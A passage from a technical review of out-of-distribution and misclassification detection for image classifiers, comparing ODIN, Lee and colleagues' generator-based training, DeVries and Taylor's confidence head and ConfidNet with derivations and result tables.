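In most of these tests the best temperature was 1,000, the highest that Liang and colleagues tried. At such a temperature the probabilities of all the classes are nearly equal, so it may seem strange that the score still works. One can see what it measures by writing out the inverse of the largest probability:

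$$\frac{1}{S_{\hat y}(x;T)} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{-(z_{\hat y}-z_i)/T}$$

When $T$ is large, every exponent is close to zero, and $e^{-u}$ is approximately $1-u$. Writing $\bar z$ for the mean of all $N$ logits, this gives

$$\frac{1}{S_{\hat y}(x;T)} \approx N - \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(z_{\hat y}-z_i) = N - \frac{N}{T}\,(z_{\hat y}-\bar z)$$

$N$ and $T$ are the same for every picture, so at high temperature the score ranks pictures by $z_{\hat y}-\bar z$, the top logit minus the mean logit. Liang and colleagues proved that the detection error approaches a constant as $T$ grows, and in their experiments little changed above a temperature of 100.

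The new ranking can put two pictures in the opposite order from the old one. For example, a three-class classifier might give one picture logits of 10, 9 and 0, and another picture logits of 5, 0 and 0.

| Logits | Top probability at $T=1$ | Top probability at $T=1000$ | Top logit minus mean logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 9, 0 | 0.73 | 0.33455 | 3.67 |
| 5, 0, 0 | 0.99 | 0.33445 | 3.33 |

With the ordinary softmax ($T=1$), the second picture scores higher, but the order flips at a temperature just above 20. At $T=1$ the score depends mainly on the gap between the two highest logits, which is 1 for the first picture and 5 for the second. As the temperature grows without bound, the score comes to depend on the gap between the highest logit and the average. The second-highest logit is only one of the logits in that average, so a close second class lowers the score much less.

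This ordering makes sense for an OOD detector because the first picture looks more familiar. It strongly resembles two known classes, while the second only moderately resembles one. An error detector needs the opposite ordering. If the ordinary probabilities were accurate, the first prediction would be wrong 27% of the time and the second about 1% of the time, so an error detector should send the first to a person.

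Liang and colleagues' explanation of why high temperatures help points to the same conflict. They expanded the score one term further, which brings in the mean squared gap between the top logit and the others. They found that among pictures with the same mean gap, this squared term tends to be larger for familiar ones because their other logits are more spread out. In their example, a CIFAR-10 picture of a dog, the logit for "cat" is close to the one for "dog", while the logit for "truck" is far below. For a TinyImageNet crop, the network gave one large output, and the rest were close together.

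At $T=1$ the dog loses some of its score because it looks a bit like a cat. A high temperature suppresses the squared term and removes this penalty, which helps distinguish CIFAR-10 from TinyImageNet. But the classifier is also fairly likely to call a dog that looks like a cat a cat, so the penalty is useful for detecting errors even though it interferes with OOD detection.

How much this matters depends on how often real pictures have logits like those in the example, which can't be determined from the algebra. Salehi and colleagues note that calibration uses a much lower temperature than ODIN does. In *DOCTOR*, Granese, Romanelli and colleagues (2021) later tuned ODIN to detect misclassifications and settled on a temperature of 1.3 and no pixel shift, which is close to plain MSP.

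### A new meaning for "misclassified"

In the title of Hendrycks and Gimpel's paper, a misclassified example is one that the classifier labels wrongly. Liang and colleagues mostly use "misclassified" for the detector's mistakes. They define the false positive rate as "the fraction of misclassified out-of-distribution samples", meaning OOD images that the detector takes for in-distribution ones. The true positive rate is the share of in-distribution images "correctly classified as in-distribution images". A CIFAR-10 image of a dog that the network confidently labels a cat therefore counts as correctly classified if the detector identifies it as in-distribution.

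They also report a "detection error", which they say measures the misclassification probability. It is the average of two rates at the usual threshold, the 5% of in-distribution pictures that the detector rejects and the share of OOD pictures that it accepts. It therefore doesn't measure how often the network gives a wrong label. For the CIFAR-100 DenseNet with uniform noise as the OOD source, ODIN's detection error was 2.8%, but the same network mislabeled 22.37% of the CIFAR-100 test pictures, a rate about eight times as high.

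The change affects which pictures count as in-distribution, as well as the vocabulary. Hendrycks and Gimpel's published image results leave out the test pictures that the classifier got wrong. Liang and colleagues describe the CIFAR test images as the positives, with no exception for misclassified ones. Under that rule, a detector loses credit for flagging a misclassified picture, as in the earlier example with six pictures.

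This puts MSP at a disadvantage. A threshold that keeps 95% of the CIFAR-100 test pictures has to let through most of the DenseNet's errors. MSP tends to give errors low scores, so the threshold has to be low, and many OOD pictures pass too. A detector can improve on this result by scoring OOD pictures lower or by scoring the classifier's mistakes higher. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) found that many newer detectors had gained in the second way. Liang and colleagues did not report how much of ODIN's gain came from each.

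### Training a network to be unsure

Lee and colleagues saw a weakness in both MSP and ODIN. Each takes a finished classifier as given, so neither can work if the classifier gives familiar and unfamiliar pictures similar outputs. They proposed training the classifier to keep the two apart, with a loss that has two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{in}}\!\left[-\log p_y(x)\right] + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{out}}\!\left[\mathrm{KL}\!\left(\mathcal{U}\,\Vert\,p(x)\right)\right]$$

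The first part is the usual cross-entropy loss, which is lower when the network gives a higher probability to the true class $y$ of each training picture. The second part, applied to OOD pictures, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence that Hendrycks and Gimpel tried as a score, but with the uniform distribution $\mathcal{U}$ and the network's output swapped. It is still zero only when the output is uniform. The constant $\beta$ sets the weight of this part. After training, one scores pictures with MSP or ODIN as before.

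Written in terms of the logits, the second part turns out to be a close relative of ODIN's score. For $N$ classes,

$$\mathrm{KL}\!\left(\mathcal{U}\,\Vert\,p(x)\right) = \log\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{z_j} - \bar z - \log N$$

The first term on the right lies between the top logit and the top logit plus $\log N$. So on OOD pictures the loss pushes down roughly the top logit minus the mean logit, which is the quantity ODIN measures at high temperature. For the two pictures above, the divergence is 2.88 for logits of 10, 9 and 0, and 2.25 for 5, 0 and 0, so by this measure too, the picture with two strong candidates is further from a uniform prediction.

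The loss trains the classifier to be totally uncertain about OOD pictures and fully confident in the true class of every training picture, however ambiguous. It has no separate target for pictures the classifier gets wrong.

### Where the unfamiliar pictures come from

The loss needs OOD images to train on, and nobody can collect examples of everything a network might meet. Lee and colleagues argued that the most useful examples lie just outside the training data, and they hoped that uncertainty learned there would spread to everything farther away. They tested the idea with two classes of points in a plane and 100 OOD training points. When they scattered the OOD points over a square 100 units wide, the classifier stayed overconfident in areas near the two classes, but when they kept the points within a square 40 units wide, it was confident only where the two classes lay.

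To produce such examples for images, they adapted a generative adversarial network (GAN). In an ordinary GAN, a generator makes artificial pictures and a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. The generator improves by fooling the discriminator, so its pictures come to resemble the training data. Lee and colleagues added the divergence from the classifier's loss to the generator's:

$$\min_G \max_D\; \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{G}\!\left[\mathrm{KL}\!\left(\mathcal{U}\,\Vert\,p(x)\right)\right] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{in}}\!\left[\log D(x)\right] + \mathbb{E}_{G}\!\left[\log\left(1-D(x)\right)\right]$$

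The added term pulls the generator towards pictures on which the classifier is unsure, which means away from the dense regions of the training data. The other two terms penalise pictures that are easy to tell from real ones, and so hold the generator close to the data. Between these pressures, the generator should settle on the boundary. Training repeats three updates:

1. The discriminator learns from a batch of real and generated pictures.
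2. The generator learns to fool the discriminator while keeping the classifier's output near uniform.
3. The classifier learns the labels of real pictures and a uniform output for generated ones.

Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of Confident-Classifiers for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, questioned both halves of this argument with experiments on points in a plane. A classifier trained on OOD points close to the data still gave highly confident predictions for many points far away, so the uncertainty had not spread. They also noted that Lee and colleagues had demonstrated the generator with a classifier already trained on OOD points around the data. Without that training, the generated points covered only part of the boundary. Vernekar and colleagues acknowledged that their mathematical argument relies on moving infinitely far from the data, so it doesn't apply directly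 to images, because pixel values have limits.

They recommended an extra "reject" class for OOD inputs instead of a uniform output. Lee and colleagues had already tried this with real images as the OOD examples, and it did worse than the uniform output. With SVHN as the training OOD set, the reject-class method detected none of the TinyImageNet images at the usual threshold.

### What the training achieved

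Lee and colleagues trained one 13-layer VGGNet on SVHN and another on CIFAR-10. The table gives the percentage of OOD pictures that MSP detected when 95% of in-distribution pictures passed, so higher is better. The fourth column shows results for networks trained against real pictures from the other dataset, and the last column for networks trained against generated pictures.

| Training data | Unfamiliar source | Ordinary training | Trained against the other dataset | Trained with the generator |
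|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 47.4 | 99.9 (used in training) | 90.1 |
| SVHN | TinyImageNet | 49.0 | 100.0 | 99.0 |
| SVHN | LSUN | 46.3 | 100.0 | 98.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 13.7 | 99.8 (used in training) | 25.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | 13.6 | 9.9 | 35.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 14.0 | 10.5 | 39.1 |

For the digit classifier, almost any kind of OOD training worked, perhaps because house numbers are fairly easy to tell from photographs of other things. After training with CIFAR-10 as the OOD data, the classifier detected nearly every picture from TinyImageNet and LSUN, though its training included neither dataset.

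Training the CIFAR-10 classifier to be less confident on SVHN's house numbers did not make it better at detecting other unfamiliar images. Its detection of SVHN rose from 13.7% to 99.8%, but its detection of TinyImageNet fell from 13.6% to 9.9% and of LSUN from 14.0% to 10.5%. Lee and colleagues suggested that SVHN did not cover the other sources well enough. If the training doesn't carry over to photographs of unknown objects, there is little reason to expect it to lower the network's confidence when it calls a blurry CIFAR-10 cat a dog.

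The generator did better on sources the network had not trained on. It raised detection of LSUN pictures from 14.0% to 39.1%, which still left most of them undetected. Lee and colleagues emphasised that this version trains only on in-distribution data. However, they used 1,000 images from each OOD dataset to choose $\beta$, the batch size and the learning rate, so here too the settings depended on the datasets used in the test.

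### The checks in the appendices

The main results in both papers measure only how well detectors separate one dataset from another. Lee and colleagues list each network's accuracy beside its detection results to show that the new loss doesn't harm classification. The CIFAR-10 network mislabelled about one test picture in five under either loss, but the table doesn't show whether it was less confident about those pictures.

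Liang and colleagues came closest to testing error detection in an appendix, where they examined whether images that the detector flags as OOD are also hard to classify. They set the threshold so that 80% of the CIFAR-10 test images passed. The DenseNet correctly classified up to 98.5% of the images above the threshold and around 82% of those below it. From these figures, about three quarters of its errors were in the lowest-scoring fifth of the images, compared with the one fifth expected from a random score.

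So ODIN's score does contain information about errors, despite the reversal in the three-logit example. But the appendix does not compare ODIN with MSP, which takes less computation, so readers cannot tell whether ODIN's changes improved or worsened error detection. Liang and colleagues presented the result as an observation about difficult images and did not use it to judge the method.

In an appendix, Lee and colleagues asked whether their classifier can indicate when it is likely to be wrong on familiar pictures, which is almost exactly Hendrycks and Gimpel's first task. But they answered with a measure of calibration, the expected calibration error. To compute it, they sorted the predictions into 20 bins by confidence and averaged the difference between mean confidence and accuracy across the bins, giving fuller bins more weight. With the generator, the calibration error fell from 18.45%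 to 14.62% on CIFAR-10 and from 5.30% to 5.13% on SVHN.

A lower calibration error does not necessarily mean a better ranking. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network was right 80.14% of the time, and the new network 81.39%. If both were overconfident in every bin, their average confidence was about 98.6% and 96.0% respectively. This small drop in confidence and small rise in accuracy would improve calibration even if confidence fell just as much on correct predictions as on wrong ones. Ordinary temperature scaling, which changes the ranking only modestly, cut the first network's calibration error much further, to 7.07%.

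Lee and colleagues could have answered their question by measuring error AUROC on the same networks. In *OpenMix*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2023) later ran that kind of test on Outlier Exposure, which applies the same penalty to a large collection of real OOD pictures. They found that Outlier Exposure made misclassifications harder to detect.

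## How does DeVries and Taylor's confidence head learn?

In February 2018, DeVries and Taylor proposed a loss that trains a confidence head, an extra output branch that gives each picture a confidence score alongside the class probabilities. The loss uses no OOD data. It depends on the pictures that the classifier gets wrong, for which Lee and colleagues' loss has no separate target.

DeVries and Taylor also started from the problem of errors, writing that neural networks are "often incapable of recognizing when their predictions may be wrong". They described OOD detection as closely related to this problem. They argued that people are generally less confident in unfamiliar situations, so a model with well-calibrated confidence should also be able to identify unfamiliar inputs. Almost all of their experiments measured OOD detection.

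### Paying for hints

A dataset records that a picture shows a dog, but not how confident a network should be about it, so the network can't learn confidence directly from labels. DeVries and Taylor explain their solution with an analogy. Suppose a student taking a test may ask for hints, and each hint carries a small penalty. The best strategy is to answer the familiar questions unaided and take hints on the rest. The number of hints taken on each question is then a rough measure of how unsure the student was.

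For a classifier, the hint is a share of the correct answer. Each training step works as follows.

1. The network processes the picture as usual up to its second-to-last layer. From there, one branch computes the class probabilities $p$. The confidence head, which has one or more layers of its own, computes a single number, and a sigmoid function squeezes it into a value $c$ between 0 and 1.
2. The training procedure mixes the probabilities with the correct answer $y$, which is 1 for the true class and 0 for every other class: $p' = c\,p + (1-c)\,y$.
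3. The task loss is the usual cross-entropy, but computed from the mixed probabilities: $\mathcal{L}_t = -\log p'_y$, where $p'_y$ is the mixed probability of the true class.
4. The price of the hint is $\mathcal{L}_c = -\log c$, which is zero when $c=1$ and grows without limit as $c$ approaches 0.
5. The total loss is $\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_t + \lambda\mathcal{L}_c$, where the weight $\lambda$ sets how expensive hints are.

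If $c$ is 1, this is ordinary training. If $c$ is close to 0, the network receives nearly the whole answer, so its task loss almost disappears, but the penalty is large. The table shows the total loss for two pictures of dogs when $\lambda$ is 0.1. The classifier gives "dog" a probability of 0.10 for the first picture and 0.99 for the second.

| $c$ | Total loss, "dog" at 0.10 | Total loss, "dog" at 0.99 |
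|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.30 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.07 |
| 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.23 |
| 0.01 | 0.47 | 0.46 |

For the first picture, a big hint reduces the prediction loss by much more than the penalty it adds, and the total loss is lowest when $c$ is about 0.1. For the second, the penalty for any hint is larger than the reduction. The head doesn't receive the label, so it can only reduce the total loss by learning to recognise, from the picture's features, which pictures the classifier is likely to get wrong.

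After training, there are no correct answers to mix in, so the network outputs its ordinary probabilities $p$ and, separately, the score $c$. DeVries and Taylor's detector marks a picture as OOD if $c$ is at or below a threshold $\delta$.

### Three repairs

The plain version of this loss did not work reliably, and DeVries and Taylor made three changes to it.

DeVries and Taylor found that with a fixed $\lambda$, $c$ often drifted to 1 for every picture during training, which made it useless as a score. They therefore set a budget $\beta$ for the penalty $\mathcal{L}_c$. After every update, the training procedure raises $\lambda$ to discourage hints if the penalty is above $\beta$, and lowers $\lambda$ if it is below. An implementation by Nielsen, in *Source code for neodroidvision.classification.loss_functions.confidence_loss*, starts with $\lambda$ at 0.1 and changes it by about 1% at a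 time, so $\lambda$ can halve in about 70 updates. DeVries and Taylor used a budget of 0.3 for all their image classifiers. They chose it so that the best threshold would be near 0.5, which they thought would be intuitive for users, and reported that budgets between 0.1 and 1.0 gave similar OOD detection.

The second problem was that hints can stop the classifier from learning. If the true class has a probability of 0.10 and $c$ is 0.1, a slight increase in that probability reduces the task loss only about a ninetieth as much as it would without the hint. Training therefore does little to improve the classifier on hard pictures, and DeVries and Taylor saw networks rely on hints instead of learning complicated boundaries between classes. They therefore gave hints on only half of each batch, so that the classifier would still learn from the full task loss on the other half.

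The third change was to make the training pictures harder, so that the network kept making errors from which the head could learn confidence. A large network can learn to classify every picture in a small training set correctly, which leaves no errors to learn from. When this happened, the head started to give low scores to easy pictures. DeVries and Taylor cropped and flipped the training pictures at random and applied Cutout, their earlier method, which masks random regions of a picture. They suggested that stopping the training early might also work.

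### What the head should learn

DeVries and Taylor explain the loss in words but do not work out which value of $c$ minimises it. The following derivation, which is not from their paper, finds that value for a simplified case.

Consider first one training picture whose true class has probability $p_y$. The loss is $-\log\left(1-c(1-p_y)\right) - \lambda\log c$. Setting its derivative with respect to $c$ to zero gives

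$$c^* = \frac{\lambda}{(1+\lambda)(1-p_y)}$$

or 1 if the formula gives more than 1. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the best $c$ is 1 whenever the true class has a probability of at least 0.91. It is 0.18 if that probability is 0.5, and 0.09 if it is 0.

But the head has to give similar scores to pictures with similar features, and the classifier may be right about some of them and wrong about others. Suppose that on a certain kind of picture the classifier always gives its chosen class a probability of 1, and is wrong with probability $q$. When it is right, the task loss is zero whatever $c$ is. When it is wrong, the true class gets only the hint, $1-c$. The expected loss is therefore

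$$-q\log(1-c) - \lambda\log c$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $q/(1-c) = \lambda/c$, and so

$$c^* = \frac{\lambda}{\lambda+q}$$

With $\lambda = 0.1$, the best $c$ is 0.67 for a kind of picture that the classifier gets wrong 5% of the time, and 0.17 for a kind it gets wrong half the time. The best $c$ falls steadily as the chance of error rises, so a head that learned it perfectly would rank pictures by their risk of error, which is the best possible ranking for an error detector.

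The result does not depend much on the assumption that the classifier is always certain. In a two-class problem, suppose its probabilities were accurate instead, so that it gave its chosen class 0.95 on the first kind of picture and 0.5 on the second. The best values of $c$ would then be about 0.61 and 0.18. Giving hints on half of the batch doesn't change the formula if the penalty applies only to that half, as in Nielsen's code. If the penalty applies to the whole batch, $\lambda$ becomes $2\lambda$, but the order of the pictures stays the same.

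The budget has a bigger effect on what $c$ means. The penalty for a kind of picture with error rate $q$ is $\log(1+q/\lambda)$, and the procedure adjusts $\lambda$ until the average penalty equals the budget $\beta$. If 90% of the training pictures have an error rate of 1% and the other 10% have an error rate of 50%, a budget of 0.3 gives a $\lambda$ of about 0.082, and $c$ is 0.89 for the easy pictures and 0.14 for the hard ones. If a better network made a tenth as many errors on both kinds, $\lambda$ would also fall to a tenth and both scores would stay the same, so a score of 0.14 would mean a 50% chance of error in the first network and a 5% chance in the second.

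So $c$ measures risk only relative to the other training pictures. It can rank them well, but it is not a calibrated probability of being right, even though it lies between 0 and 1. This also explains why networks that had memorised their training set gave low scores to easy pictures. As the errors vanish, $\lambda$ keeps falling until the head has used up its budget by lowering $c$ over differences that hardly matter.

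An experiment by DeVries and Taylor on points in a plane fits the formula. They generated 500 training points in two classes, with each class in two opposite corners of a square, and added varying amounts of noise to blur the boundaries. The head gave low confidence where the classes mixed and high confidence where there was only one. When they added more noise but kept the budget fixed, the lowest confidence values rose. The formula implies this too, because more errors raise $\lambda$, and a higher $\lambda$ raises $c$ at any given error rate. DeVries and Taylor concluded that noisier datasets may need a larger budget to keep the score close to 0 for misclassified and OOD examples.

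The loss uses only labelled training pictures and no OOD inputs, so training doesn't set a value of $c$ for a bedroom or a patch of noise shown to a CIFAR-10 classifier. The score for such a picture depends on how the head generalizes from what it has learned about errors. The score may well be low if unfamiliar pictures produce features like those of pictures that are hard to classify, but the loss doesn't guarantee this, so it needs to be tested.

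### Results on unfamiliar pictures

DeVries and Taylor trained a DenseNet, a Wide ResNet and a 13-layer VGGNet on SVHN and on CIFAR-10. As OOD data, they used the four versions of TinyImageNet and LSUN and a smaller scene collection called iSUN. They also pooled all five sets, which makes the task more realistic because a single threshold has to work for every source. The table gives results for the pooled set as percentages averaged over five runs. False positive rates are measured at a 95% true positive rate.

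| Training data | Network | False positives, MSP | False positives, confidence head | Test error without head | Test error with head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | DenseNet | 12.2 | 4.2 | 2.89 | 2.77 |
| SVHN | Wide ResNet | 15.7 | 5.3 | 2.77 | 2.66 |
| SVHN | VGGNet | 14.2 | 4.3 | 3.05 | 2.98 |
| CIFAR-10 | DenseNet | 40.9 | 28.9 | 4.17 | 4.39 |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet | 36.1 | 23.3 | 3.25 | 3.46 |
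| CIFAR-10 | VGGNet | 41.6 | 19.2 | 5.28 | 5.44 |

The confidence head misclassified fewer OOD images as in-distribution than MSP did on every network, and on SVHN it removed about two thirds of these false positives. The classifiers' own error rates changed by at most about 0.2 percentage points, falling on SVHN and rising on CIFAR-10.

The MSP figures come from separate networks trained without a head, so the comparison combines the effects of the new score and the new training. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018) came closer to isolating the score's effect. It used DeVries and Taylor's public code to train Wide ResNets and took both MSP and the head's score from classifiers trained that way. Averaged over a wider range of OOD sources, the head's false positive rate was lower than MSP's on CIFAR-10 (38.7% against 49.3%) and CIFAR-100 (47.9% against 55.6%), but slightly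 higher on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes (66.9% against 64.3%).

On pure noise, the head's effect varied widely between networks. For the DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, the head cut the false positive rate on uniform noise from 74.9% to 11.7%. For the VGGNet, it raised the rate from 20.7% to 65.7% on uniform noise and from 31.1% to 84.1% on Gaussian noise. The VGGNet's good result in the table doesn't reflect these failures because the pooled set contains only real pictures. One would expect such differences between networks if the loss doesn't determine the score on unfamiliar inputs.

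A further experiment in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* added the missing term to the loss, a penalty on high confidence for pictures from a large and varied outside collection, none of which came from the test sources. The false positive rate fell from 38.7% to 20.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 66.9% to 20.1% on TinyImageNet. The head could evidently learn to recognise unfamiliar pictures much better, but it needed examples of them in training.

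DeVries and Taylor also compared their method with ODIN. To make the comparison fair, they gave the head a version of ODIN's pixel shift, which changes each pixel's value slightly in the direction that raises $c$. They used 1,000 images from each OOD dataset to choose the size of the shift for both methods.

| Training data | Network | ODIN | Head without shift | Head with shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
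| SVHN | DenseNet | 8.6 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| SVHN | Wide ResNet | 13.4 | 5.3 | 5.2 |
| SVHN | VGGNet | 7.3 | 4.3 | 4.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | DenseNet | 7.8 | 28.9 | 16.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet | 25.0 | 23.3 | 18.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | VGGNet | 20.2 | 19.2 | 11.2 |

These are false positive rates on the pooled pictures, in percent. The head with the shift beat ODIN everywhere except on the DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, where ODIN wrongly accepted half as many OOD pictures. The shift helped the head a lot on CIFAR-10 and hardly at all on SVHN. Even without the shift, the head beat ODIN in the same five cases, and that version doesn't involve tuning a pixel shift on the datasets used in the test.

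### Errors as a stand-in for unfamiliar inputs

The false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate measures how well a detector ranks inputs, but using the detector requires choosing a threshold. If examples of the OOD inputs are available, one can try many thresholds and keep the best, but usually they aren't. DeVries and Taylor proposed using the classifier's own mistakes instead. They take labelled pictures that the network did not train on, find the threshold that best separates correct predictions from misclassifications, and use it to detect OOD inputs.

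They measured how much this substitution worsened detection using Liang and colleagues' detection error, which averages the share of pictures wrongly rejected and the share wrongly accepted, but they did not measure it at the 95% threshold. The table shows this error, in percent, for CIFAR-10 against the pooled pictures, with the threshold chosen each way.

| Network | MSP, threshold from OOD pictures | MSP, threshold from errors | Head, threshold from OOD pictures | Head, threshold from errors |
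|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | 11.6 | 11.8 | 10.9 | 12.7 |
| Wide ResNet | 12.4 | 12.5 | 9.7 | 10.6 |
| VGGNet | 11.7 | 12.3 | 9.1 | 10.8 |

No result gets much worse with the substitute threshold. DeVries and Taylor noted that it was always higher than the best threshold for OOD detection, so it makes the detector more cautious and sends more of the familiar pictures to a person.

However, the substitution raises the head's detection error by 0.9 to 1.8 points and MSP's by only 0.1 to 0.6, which puts MSP ahead for the DenseNet. Classification errors were therefore a better substitute for OOD inputs when MSP supplied the score than when the head did, even though it is the head's loss that concerns those errors. The reason is unclear from these numbers. The head's best thresholds for the two tasks may be further apart, or its detection error may rise faster as the threshold moves away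 from the best value.

Hendrycks and Gimpel wanted to detect a classifier's errors, but this procedure uses such errors as a convenient set of labelled examples for tuning a detector of unfamiliar inputs.

### Was the head tested on errors?

Because the threshold came from misclassified pictures, DeVries and Taylor wrote that the procedure also yields "an optimal misclassification detector". The threshold is optimal only in that it best separates correct from incorrect predictions with that score. Every score, even one assigned at random, has a best threshold, so the claim doesn't imply that the head separates the two groups better than MSP does, or even that it separates them well.

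A reader can nearly answer that question from a figure in the paper. For each of the three networks, DeVries and Taylor plotted detection error against the threshold for both MSP and the head. One curve is for separating CIFAR-10 pictures from the pooled OOD pictures, and the other is for separating correctly classified CIFAR-10 pictures from misclassified ones. The lowest point of the second curve is the score's best detection error on misclassifications, so the head can be compared with MSP there. But they used the curves only to show that the two tasks have similar best thresholds. They gave no numbers for error detection and did not discuss which score did better at it.

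As in Liang and colleagues' tests, the OOD curve counts every CIFAR-10 test picture as in-distribution, including the 5.44% that the VGGNet with a head misclassified. In the error test, the head should reject those same pictures. Its loss trains it to give them low scores, and if it did so for all of them, they would add 2.7 points to its OOD detection error, which was only 9.1 in total. Some of the OOD error in the main results may therefore come from the head correctly giving low scores to misclassified pictures.

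DeVries and Taylor soon tested the head on failure detection themselves, in *Leveraging Uncertainty Estimates for Predicting Segmentation Quality* (2018). They used its score to help a second network spot badly drawn outlines of skin lesions. They had expected the score to work better than MSP because of its OOD results, but the two performed about equally, with AUROCs of 88.3% for the head's score and 88.4% for MSP.

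The hints have since worked better in machine translation. In *Learning Confidence for Transformer-based Neural Machine Translation* (2022), Lu, Zeng and colleagues added a confidence head to a translation network to score each translated word. Hints early in training made the translations much worse, so they replaced the budget with a hint penalty that starts high and falls steadily. They also connected the head to the lower layers of the part of the network that produces the translation, because predicting words and confidence from the same top layer overburdened it. As in the original method, only half of each batch received hints. Two graduate students marked the words in 250 translated sentences as acceptable or wrong. The head separated acceptable words from wrong ones with an AUROC of 85.9%, against 72.6% for MSP. This is one test on a different kind of network, but it fits the derivation,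 in which the loss trains an error predictor.

### ConfidNet, a head with a different target

Corbière, Thome and colleagues (2019), in *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence*, designed a confidence head specifically to detect misclassifications. They noted that MSP is the largest probability by definition, so it tends to be high even when the prediction is wrong. They proposed using the true class's probability instead. For example, a classifier might give one picture of a dog a probability of 0.6 for "dog" and 0.3 for "cat", and another picture of a dog the reverse. MSP is 0.6 for both, but the true class's probability is 0.6 for the first, which the classifier got right, and 0.3 for the second, which it got wrong.

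If the true class has a probability above 1/2, the prediction must be correct, because no other class can have a higher one. If that probability is below $1/K$, where $K$ is the number of classes, the prediction must be wrong, because the largest of $K$ probabilities is at least $1/K$. Between these values the prediction can be correct or wrong, but Corbière and colleagues found very little overlap between the two cases in practice.

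Nobody knows the true class of a new picture, so this score can't be computed directly. Corbière and colleagues trained a network called ConfidNet in three stages to estimate the score.

1. They train a classifier in the ordinary way and then freeze it.
2. They attach a head of five layers to the classifier's second-to-last layer. For each training picture, the head outputs a number $\hat c$ between 0 and 1, and its loss is the squared difference $(\hat c - p_y)^2$ from the probability that the frozen classifier gives to the true class.
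3. They make a copy of the layers that extract features and adjust the copy to improve $\hat c$. The original layers continue to make the predictions, so the classifier's answers don't change.

DeVries and Taylor trained the classifier and the head together, so the head's hints affect what the classifier learns and which errors it makes. With ConfidNet the errors stay fixed, so one can compare $\hat c$ with MSP on the same mistakes.

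Corbière and colleagues wrote that DeVries and Taylor's method differs from theirs in focusing on OOD detection and in training the score and the classifier together. They also wrote that the method uses the score to mix in the correct answer, whereas their own target is suited to predicting errors. The derivation above suggests that the two targets are more similar than they appear. For a single training picture, the best $c$ in DeVries and Taylor's loss, like Corbière and colleagues' target, depends only on the true class's probability, and it never falls when that probability rises. In the simplified case where the classifier is always certain, the true class's probability is 1 when the classifier is right and 0 when it is wrong. A squared loss trains the head to output the average of these values, which is $1-q$.

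| Chance of error $q$ | DeVries and Taylor's head, $\lambda=0.1$ | ConfidNet |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| 0.2 | 0.33 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.00 |

Both columns rank the pictures in the same order, so in this case the two heads would be equally good error detectors. But ConfidNet's values are easier to interpret, since they equal the chance that the prediction is right and don't depend on a penalty weight that changes during training.

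ConfidNet also has few errors to learn from. Corbière and colleagues tried training the head on a tenth of the data, which they had held out from the classifier. The head generally did worse, because this small set contained no more errors than the full training set. Held-out pictures gave a slightly better head only on CIFAR-100, where the classifier was right on 96% of its training pictures but 66% of the held-out ones. They also tried the most direct target, a label for whether each prediction is right. On CIFAR-10, this gave an AUPR for errors of 48.0%, compared with 49.9% when the target was the true class's probability. They suggested that a graded target carries more information when only a few predictions are wrong.

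The two papers differ most clearly in their tests. Corbière and colleagues compared how well ConfidNet and MSP separated correct from incorrect predictions on the same classifiers, in five image classification settings and one where a network labels every pixel of a street scene. ConfidNet did better in all six, but it raised the error AUROC by only 0.2 to 0.7 points (from 91.5% to 92.1% on CIFAR-10, for instance). The AUPR for errors rose more, by between 1.7 points on CIFAR-100 and 19.7 points for a small network on MNIST. For CIFAR-10 and SVHN, they also plotted the error rate among accepted answers at each level of coverage, which is close to what a user of such a system needs to know.

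Jaeger and colleagues pointed out that nobody had compared the two heads with each other before their own 2022 benchmark, in which both struggled to beat MSP. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) included classifiers trained with both methods, and simple scores computed from the class probabilities were still the best at detecting misclassifications.

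## Why can a good detector of unfamiliar inputs miss errors?

Jaeger and colleagues argue that most papers on OOD detection state the goal of detecting a classifier's failures, but then measure how well a score predicts an outlier label that doesn't depend on the classifier's answers. They accept such a label in anomaly detection, where there may be no classifier. They object to papers that train a classifier and cite its failures as motivation, but never check whether the score finds them.

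Jaeger and colleagues cite six papers as examples, but their criticism fits some of them much better than others. It fits Hendrycks and Gimpel's paper poorly, because they made error prediction a separate task and tested it on nine datasets. Jaeger and colleagues also list that paper under misclassification detection. The criticism does apply to the paper's abnormality module, which Hendrycks and Gimpel never tested on errors.

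Liang and colleagues define their problem as deciding whether an image comes from the training distribution, and they test this. But someone who wants to catch misclassifications learns little from the result.

The citation "Lee et al., 2018" in Jaeger and colleagues' paper is easy to misread. It refers to *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, a later method by the same four researchers who proposed the training method with the generator. The reference list doesn't include that training method, which would have been a weak example anyway because Lee and colleagues also define their problem as telling two distributions apart.

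This criticism applies most to DeVries and Taylor, who say they will address unrecognised errors and OOD detection together but report detection results only for OOD inputs.

How much the mismatch matters depends on how much the best score for detecting unfamiliar inputs differs from the best score for detecting errors. In the ideal case where all the probabilities are known, statistical theory gives both scores exactly.

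### The best score for errors

Suppose one knows the true probability $P(y\mid x)$ of each class $y$ for every familiar picture $x$. A classifier that names the most probable class is then wrong with probability

$$r(x) = 1 - \max_y P(y\mid x)$$

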